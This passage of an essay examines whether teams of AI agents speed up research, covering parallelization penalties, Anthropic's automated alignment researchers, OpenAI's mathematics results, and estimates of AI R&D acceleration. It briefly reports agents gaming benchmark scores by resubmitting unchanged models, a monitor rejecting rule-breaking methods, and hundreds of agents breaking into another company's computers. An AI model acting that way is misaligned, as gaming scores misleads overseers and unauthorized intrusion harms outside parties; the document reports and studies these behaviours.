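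The exception matters for research. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and the more it has to read, the more easily it overlooks something. According to the study, a single agent's advantage depends on handling its context perfectly, which models don't do. A reasoning puzzle fits easily in one agent's context, but months of experiments and code may not, so a team could still be the better choice for a long project.

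*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several other studies in which the gains leveled off or reversed as agents joined. The explanations are redundant work, too little variety and the growing cost of coordination. (The title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.)

People may also be getting better at organizing agents. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an older and a newer version of its swarm (a large group of agents working in parallel) build the database program SQLite from scratch. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. Cursor was testing its own product, but the test compares two ways of organizing the same job, which historians of the wartime programs could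 not do.

The agents may not need people to organize them. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected that people would have to design groups of agents carefully, much as they would a company. He now thinks organizing work is another thing AI can learn to do (*The Dot and the Swarm*, 2026). If so, the poor coordination in the 2025 experiments reflects the limits of that year's models as much as the limits of agent teams in general.

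### More agents or longer thinking

An AI model usually does better on a hard problem if it thinks for longer, producing more tokens before it answers. Toby Ord's *Swarm Scaling* (2026), summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, compares this with adding more agents. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm therefore produced about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the four worked at the same time, they could finish in about half the time.

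Ord describes the loss from running agents in parallel with λ, the exponent economists use for the parallelization penalty. Having ten times as many agents is worth 10^λ times as much thinking by one agent, which he puts at three to five times. Imas and colleagues put λ at 0.48 to 0.68. This is a heavier penalty than MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.75 for human research, but a lighter one than the 0.4 used as a harsh assumption in the debate about AutomatedCorp.

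Ord had hoped for a lower number, because a severe penalty would make an intelligence explosion less likely. But the number does not prove that an explosion will happen. His comparison measures agents against longer thinking, which also has diminishing returns, so ten agents could be worth four times as much thinking and still produce much less than four times as many discoveries.

For large teams, y in the model of Imas and colleagues plays the same role as λ. Putting Ord's range into their formula shows that output per agent is highest in teams of only two to four agents. Total output keeps rising beyond that size, so a company in a hurry has good reason to run a far larger team and accept less output per agent. Imas and colleagues say the estimate probably understates the value of teams because it ignores the time they save.

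### Five automated researchers with a forum

The most detailed test of a research team made of AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The agents' task was to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and giving in to tricks that get around safety training. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten, so the agents could quickly test their ideas.

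The work went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research on the problem.
2. Five more agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and each chose a method to try.
3. Each agent wrote a short paper describing its method before seeing any result.
4. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by training on the benchmark.
5. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
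6. A separate program scored the result and posted it, with the code, to a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents could read.

The agents repeated steps 2 to 6 for up to 48 hours. They were scored on how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score they closed. Raising a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark, for example, closed half of the gap. The overall score was a geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not score well by improving only the easiest.

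The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it brought the model's score on an automated audit of its behavior to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

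For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

This result is impressive, but it isn't a fair comparison of human and AI talent, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as one. The researchers got one attempt each and never saw how their ideas performed. The agents made roughly 150 attempts at each problem and learned from every score. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the best attempt was. An agent costs about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150 an hour, so giving them as many attempts would have been very expensive.

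Other findings suggest the agents won by searching more rather than by having better ideas. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and another 30 from whatever the agents chose, and both groups did about equally well. On two of the problems, an AI judge scored the agents' winning methods 39 and 42 for novelty, and the human ideas 36 and 41.

Chen and colleagues removed the agents' forum in a run on flattery. The share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, so about a quarter of their progress seems to have depended on reading one another's results. Removing the literature survey lowered the share slightly more, from 29.4% to 20.7%. But each condition had only one run, and the complete system scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in the other. Unless the two comparisons used different settings, chance alone can produce a difference about as large as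 the forum's apparent benefit.

The agents also tended to choose similar methods. On the flattery problem, 98% of their methods trained the small model on its own answers after removing the flattery. On the power-seeking problem, 95% used one family of training methods. This didn't seem to hurt them, since agents that tried a wider variety of ideas did no better, and on two problems the agents switched to another approach once it scored higher. With a benchmark, everyone can see immediately when the popular idea has stopped working. Research without such a score is harder, and so is choosing which question to study. AI models have done poorly at choosing questions in separate tests of research taste.

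### Mathematics with little organization

OpenAI's mathematics results came from much less elaborate teamwork. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

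The model made progress on about one problem in eleven with hardly any human direction. Separate problems suit copied researchers well because none depends on another. Nobody needed to design a research program, assign parts of it and combine the results, as the managers of the radar laboratory had to. Each problem may still have had more than one agent, since a single prompt can set a whole group to work.

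The month before, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that work did use a huge team of agents. The 10,000 agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, according to *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the OpenAI researcher of that name. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, estimates that a person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to produce as much.

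Brown sees a large team mainly as a way to save time. One agent is more efficient because it has all the context, but nobody wants to wait three years for its answer. If Ord's exponents held for 10,000 agents that all worked for the full 88 hours, one agent would have needed between ten months and five years to do the same amount of useful thinking. Nobody knows whether the exponents hold at that size, and Brown says there isn't yet very good science on teams so large.

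Patel was surprised that the parallelization penalty wasn't bigger. But Imas and colleagues cite Brown, who works on multi-agent systems, as attributing less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. In a Chinese account of the interview, 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* ("88 Hours Equal 4,000 Years of One Person's Thinking"), Brown's remark is about Navier–Stokes in particular. He says there that the success came mainly from a general and very powerful model, and that the multi-agent part was flashy and contributed 10% at most.

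This is the best recent testimony on the side of talent, partly because Brown has every reason to exaggerate the importance of his own specialty. It also supports skeptics such as Ramez Naam, who doubts in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that swarms will make AI dramatically more capable. But the figure is offhand, and it's hard to say what a share of the credit means when the result needed both a strong model and many agents. A weak model would have failed with any number of agents. A strong one working alone might have succeeded years later, and that delay matters a lot if the question is speed.

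As Jones argued, mathematics suits AI unusually well, and a proof is also relatively easy to check. In 许's account, Brown contrasts mathematics with machine learning, where experiments often have to run one after another, no matter how many agents are waiting for the results.

### Why copies might cooperate better than people

Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human organizations get less efficient as they grow. People have limited attention and memory. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so some of it doesn't get across when they explain their work. Their career interests can also conflict with the organization's goal.

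Copies of one AI model could avoid much of the waste in human science. They have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so they represent ideas in the same way. One copy can give another its entire working state, including code, half-finished derivations and notes. Nobody has to persuade a copy to abandon a favorite theory for the sake of the team. Yudkowsky had something close to this in mind when he predicted that AI would avoid most of that waste.

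Agents in experiments have used little of this potential. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote papers with abstracts and references and posted them to a forum, much as human scientists do. They started each attempt in a fresh session, with a file of notes instead of a full memory. Sharing everything also has a drawback, because the receiving agent has to fit it into its own limited context. If a hundred agents shared their complete working state with one another, each would have a hundred times as much to read.

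AI agents sometimes cheat even though they have no careers to advance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might give it a higher score. Cheating was rare, but it resembled what people do when a ranking matters more than the work. Even when agents are trained as a team, they easily settle into working independently instead of dividing up the task, according to OpenAI findings reported by Imas and colleagues.

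### Shared blind spots

Suppose a reviewer misses one serious mistake in ten. If three such reviewers fail independently, all three will miss the same mistake only one time in a thousand. If they are copies with the same blind spot, together they will still miss one in ten, however many copies are added.

Imas and colleagues cite 2004 work by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the most able ones, because the most able tend to get stuck in the same places. The American bomb program had a similar weakness even though its members were different people, and the British had to point out that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons. A company that runs millions of copies of its best model has no such outsiders unless it deliberately brings some in.

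*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research on making AI safe could look convincing but contain a systematic error that neither the agents nor the people supervising them notice. The paper sets aside the possibility that the agents sabotage the work or fail to find a solution. Unnoticed errors are most likely in what it calls fuzzy tasks, where no test can settle whether the answer is right. A larger team would produce such research faster without making it any more reliable.

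False beliefs can also spread between agents, as they did in the uncoordinated teams that Kim and colleagues tested. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents jointly broke into another company's computers, misled in part by shared false beliefs about how a test was graded. This shows that large groups of agents can coordinate very well on an aim nobody gave them.

Companies can take steps to reduce blind spots. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that could submit a method only if an AI judge rated it new enough. The winning methods scored much higher for novelty (64 and 66, instead of 39 and 42) and did at least as well on the benchmarks. On the broader audit of behavior, one did much better than the usual method and the other did worse.

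A company could also mix different AI models in one team, or train some copies as specialists. The team would then have something like the coders and writers who beat the more able AI in the model of Imas and colleagues. Being identical causes copies' worst weakness as colleagues, but it also gives them part of their advantage. Models with different weights can't simply adopt each other's working state, and would have to explain themselves in words, as people do.

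## What AI companies' own research shows so far

AI companies already use agents for much of their own research, and in 2026 some began to publish figures on it. Most of the figures count activity, such as lines of code or finished tasks. Estimating the speed of progress from activity requires further assumptions, and few people have tried to measure the speed directly.

### How much of the work AI does

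OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", in November. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

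In the September study, an AI classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with an unclear outcome. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over and may keep the ones they expect an agent to fail, so the 46% doesn't apply to research as a whole. If they hand over harder tasks as agents improve, the rise from 23% understates the improvement.

In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. In the September study, the agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored experiments, and very little of their output was high-level planning. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with technical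 problems saw fewer visitors, and one team ended its office hours.

Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude Now Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work"), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records and internal messages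 and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude looked into how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. No type was fully automated, but Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work.

Part of the jump from 1% to 26% in six months comes from the grading, because work that moves from just below the threshold for "led" to just above it counts as a full change. Claude also graded its own work, and nobody knows whether it grades strictly.

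### Why more output need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project takes four weeks of writing code, four of waiting for experiments to run, and two of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes six weeks instead of ten, so research goes only about 1.7 times as fast. If everyone else's coding is instant too, they may all send more experiments to the same chips, which would make the wait longer.

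Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's code counts. Suppose coding used to take half of everyone's time, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding then took no time at all, people could at most double the amount of code they produce, because the other work would fill their time. So a 45-fold increase means either that quickly written code has replaced some of the other work or that much of the extra code has little value. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter's experience fits the second explanation, at least for products. The commenter's team can test more ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

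Even if coding and other work could replace each other fairly easily, with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, 45 times as much code would make research only 6.7 times as fast. OpenAI also warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its activity figures. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had far more compute by then.

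Asking researchers how much faster they have become is an unreliable alternative, because people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) has since found signs that newer tools speed programmers up, but many programmers now refuse to do any tasks without AI, which makes the experiment hard to repeat.

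In one Anthropic staff survey, employees reported that Mythos, a powerful model from the spring of 2026, had made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that outsiders could learn little about the risk from it, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

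### An outside estimate of the speedup

The best direct estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

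Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

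METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is a large effect for agents that mostly don't set the direction of research, but small compared with a 45-fold rise in code.

Other factors could have sped up progress at the same time. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and traced it to reasoning models, which think at length before they answer. But the first of these models came out in September 2024, well inside METR's comparison period, so their arrival can't by itself explain a speedup after October 2025. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's abilities might come from an unusually large increase in training compute. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident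 that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the parts removed. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check the analysis behind that judgment.

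Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the comparison of SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp, had predicted a much smaller speedup for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

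### Long tasks and research taste

AI agents have improved fastest at tasks with clear answers. METR measures a model's time horizon: the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, from November 2026, METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), somewhat faster than the 131 days that Tadepalli assumed in his model of an intelligence explosion.

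Models can complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, while OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, but the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's tasks come with full instructions and checkable answers, while a task inside a company may depend on things nobody has written down. An outsider who attempts one of METR's tasks also has to learn a lot that an OpenAI employee would already know, so the hours in the two studies are not equivalent. OpenAI's figure also leaves out tasks that an agent completed after a hint. In OpenAI's September study, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

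Research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort, is much harder to test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored at about chance, and one scored below it.

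With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would often score between 40 and 60%. The best model's score was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the newer models' lower scores don't prove they have worse taste than older ones. The gap between the best model and the humans is harder to attribute to chance.

But the answers in TASTE are expert opinions, and experts can be wrong about which research will succeed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems in some cases beat human experts at predicting which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks. AI systems may have better taste in research that can be scored than in research that someone has to judge. Anthropic's team of automated researchers also did well on research that could be scored.

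In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. Epoch AI then built a larger test from jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models scored 65% on average.

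A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones. None met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious problem in a company that relied on copies of one model to check each other's research.

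In the trial, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. So models with similar benchmark results can perform very differently as researchers. The trial covers one small organization that studies AI but doesn't build it, so the scores may not carry over to a lab that does. But the models' weaknesses look like a lack of talent, and running more copies of the same model would do little to fix them.

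### Meta, DeepSeek and other uneven competitors

AI companies pursue the same goals with different mixes of people, chips and management, much as the wartime powers did. Meta came closest to testing what happens when a rich company uses its money to recruit talent.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed many users. That June, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence laboratory. Meta then recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals, reportedly offering some pay packages worth over $100 million. The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said it could now match a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the training compute.

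Talent explains at most part of that gain, because the whole field improved during that year. If the compute needed to reach a given level halves every eight months, a year of ordinary progress cuts it by a factor of 2.8, leaving a factor of about 3.5 specific to Meta. Llama 4 was also an easy model to beat. Meta also changed more than its talent. It was buying huge numbers of chips, it reorganized its AI division several times, and it cut about 600 jobs there in October 2025.

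The new recruits also knew how their former employers trained models. In the wartime bomb programs, a hint from another team sometimes saved more time than a new idea would have. The same could be true at Meta. If so, Meta was partly paying for knowledge that any competent researcher from a leading company could have supplied. The strongest public models in December 2026 still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

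Chinese companies offer the opposite case, since US export rules limit the chips they can buy. DeepSeek says in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained the model in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with the rules. The run would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, a small fraction of what people thought a model of that quality required, though this figure excludes all the earlier experiments.

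In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, credited both talent and organization for the company's progress. Most of his researchers were recent graduates of top Chinese universities, and none of them were famous. Anyone with an idea could use the company's chips without asking for approval, and one of its most important efficiency gains began as a young researcher's personal interest. But Liang also said that money had never been a problem for the company, and that its real problem was the ban on advanced chips.

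DeepSeek's success is hard to interpret because a follower has an easier job than a leader. The company could read what American laboratories had published and see from their products what was possible. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Outsiders don't know how many chips DeepSeek had. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the American ones. That gap would fit the view that clever engineering can make up for much of a chip shortage but not all of it, though a lag in talent or data would produce the same gap.

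Some new companies with famous founders released few products. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and raised $3 billion within a year. By the end of 2025 it had not released a model, and it didn't plan to sell anything before it had built superintelligence, so outsiders can't tell how fast its research is going. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, started Thinking Machines Lab with several well-known colleagues. It raised $2 billion and released a tool for customizing other people's models in October 2025. By January 2026 it had lost at least three of its founders to Meta and OpenAI. A company that relies on human researchers can lose them in a week, but a company that uses AI researchers that can be copied doesn't face that risk.

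Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, invested heavily in compute. Within two years, its Grok 3 model was near the top of many benchmarks, helped by a cluster of about 200,000 chips. Few companies have caught up so quickly. But xAI's compute did not give it a lasting lead, and half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026. The founders included experienced researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so xAI isn't an example of compute without talent, which nobody has seriously tried.

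### What would slow a fully automated company

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports the results of interviews in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They discussed a thought experiment in which 30 digital copies with the same skills replace each employee of an AI company. Each copy thinks 30 times as fast as the employee, so the company can do 900 times as much thinking for its research. Compute for experiments grows at its usual rate, and the company has enough extra compute to run the copies.

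Most of the researchers thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said his company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. The researchers' estimates of overall progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times the normal pace, and they stressed how unsure they were. The last column of the table gives each researcher's view of how much a company would gain by assigning people and chips to the right projects.

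| Researcher | Pace of AI progress | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments | Better use of people and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster | 15% faster | 20% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than fixing bugs | About as much as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | Little effect |
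| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 10 to 15% faster | 5% faster |

The researchers disagree most about organization. One expects almost no gain from better priorities, while another thinks better priorities could speed up a project a hundredfold. One researcher argued that human companies waste a lot of effort because some teams do work of doubtful value and executives can't absorb all the information they need. AI copies that share weights might coordinate better. But the same researcher guessed that most progress comes from a few exceptional experiments, which companies already run despite their bad management.

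Another worried that the copies would slow each other down. They might find it hard to divide the work, or spend their time reviewing one another's code, as engineers do in large companies.

If 900 times as much thinking makes progress 2 to 20 times as fast, the rate of progress is proportional to the amount of thinking raised to a power between 0.1 and 0.44. This is much lower than the 0.75 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, mainly because the researchers expected to run short of experiments. Their highest estimate matches the guess of 20 times for AutomatedCorp, although AutomatedCorp's researchers are also far more talented than today's.

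The researchers disagreed about how to get around the compute shortage. Small experiments need little compute and are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them, so a company with abundant AI labor could run far more of them. But some methods work only on large models. One researcher said that training a model on human ratings might not have improved GPT-2, although it worked well on GPT-3. Others suggested projects that need little compute, such as writing better instructions for existing models or having the AI copies write high-quality training data for their successors. One expected the company to use its agents to earn money for more chips.

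The sample was only five people from the interviewers' own network, and in March 2024 none of them had worked with anything like today's agents. One said he was glad that others saw compute as a bottleneck, because he found the idea of an explosion through software alone terrifying. People who want such a limit to exist may be too quick to believe in it.

An incident at OpenAI gives some support to the claim about a backlog of experiments. On August 7, 2026, the company found early signs that its GPT-6 Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted the model to more secure environments. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training with models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers assigned chips equal to about 85% of that loss to work on other models. They had other experiments ready, as one would expect if chips were scarcer than ideas. But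 a company will find some use for expensive chips even if it is short of good ideas, and OpenAI didn't report whether the substitute experiments were as useful.

### What companies could measure next

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose more than a dozen measurements of how far AI has automated AI research and of the consequences. They note that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and that a high score may not mean higher productivity in a real company. They designed the measurements mainly to track automation and human oversight, but several would also help locate the bottleneck.

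| Measurement | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | The jobs that agents can't take over, since those would fill more of the working day |
| How a company divides its compute | Whether agents and experiments compete for the same chips |
| Compute's share of research spending | How readily companies replace staff with compute |
| Number of researchers | Whether companies still want more people as agents improve |
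| Randomized comparisons of people and AI | Which research tasks AI does well outside benchmarks |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has begun to choose the direction of research |

Figures on compute would be especially useful. When Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily compute can replace researchers, they had to guess how much compute companies used for research. With real figures for several companies and years, economists could repeat the calculation without guessing. These figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report some of them confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

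Anthropic now publishes its automation index, a breakdown of its compute, and figures on how it supervises agents. Its automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity for further checks each week, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. If Anthropic required people to read many more of these records, human attention could become a bottleneck long before chips did. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk staff. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish their progress toward self-improving AI.

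None of the measurements in the table would distinguish poor coordination from a lack of good ideas. A company could get closer by measuring what share of its agents' experiments repeat one that another agent has already run, and whether that share rises as it adds agents.
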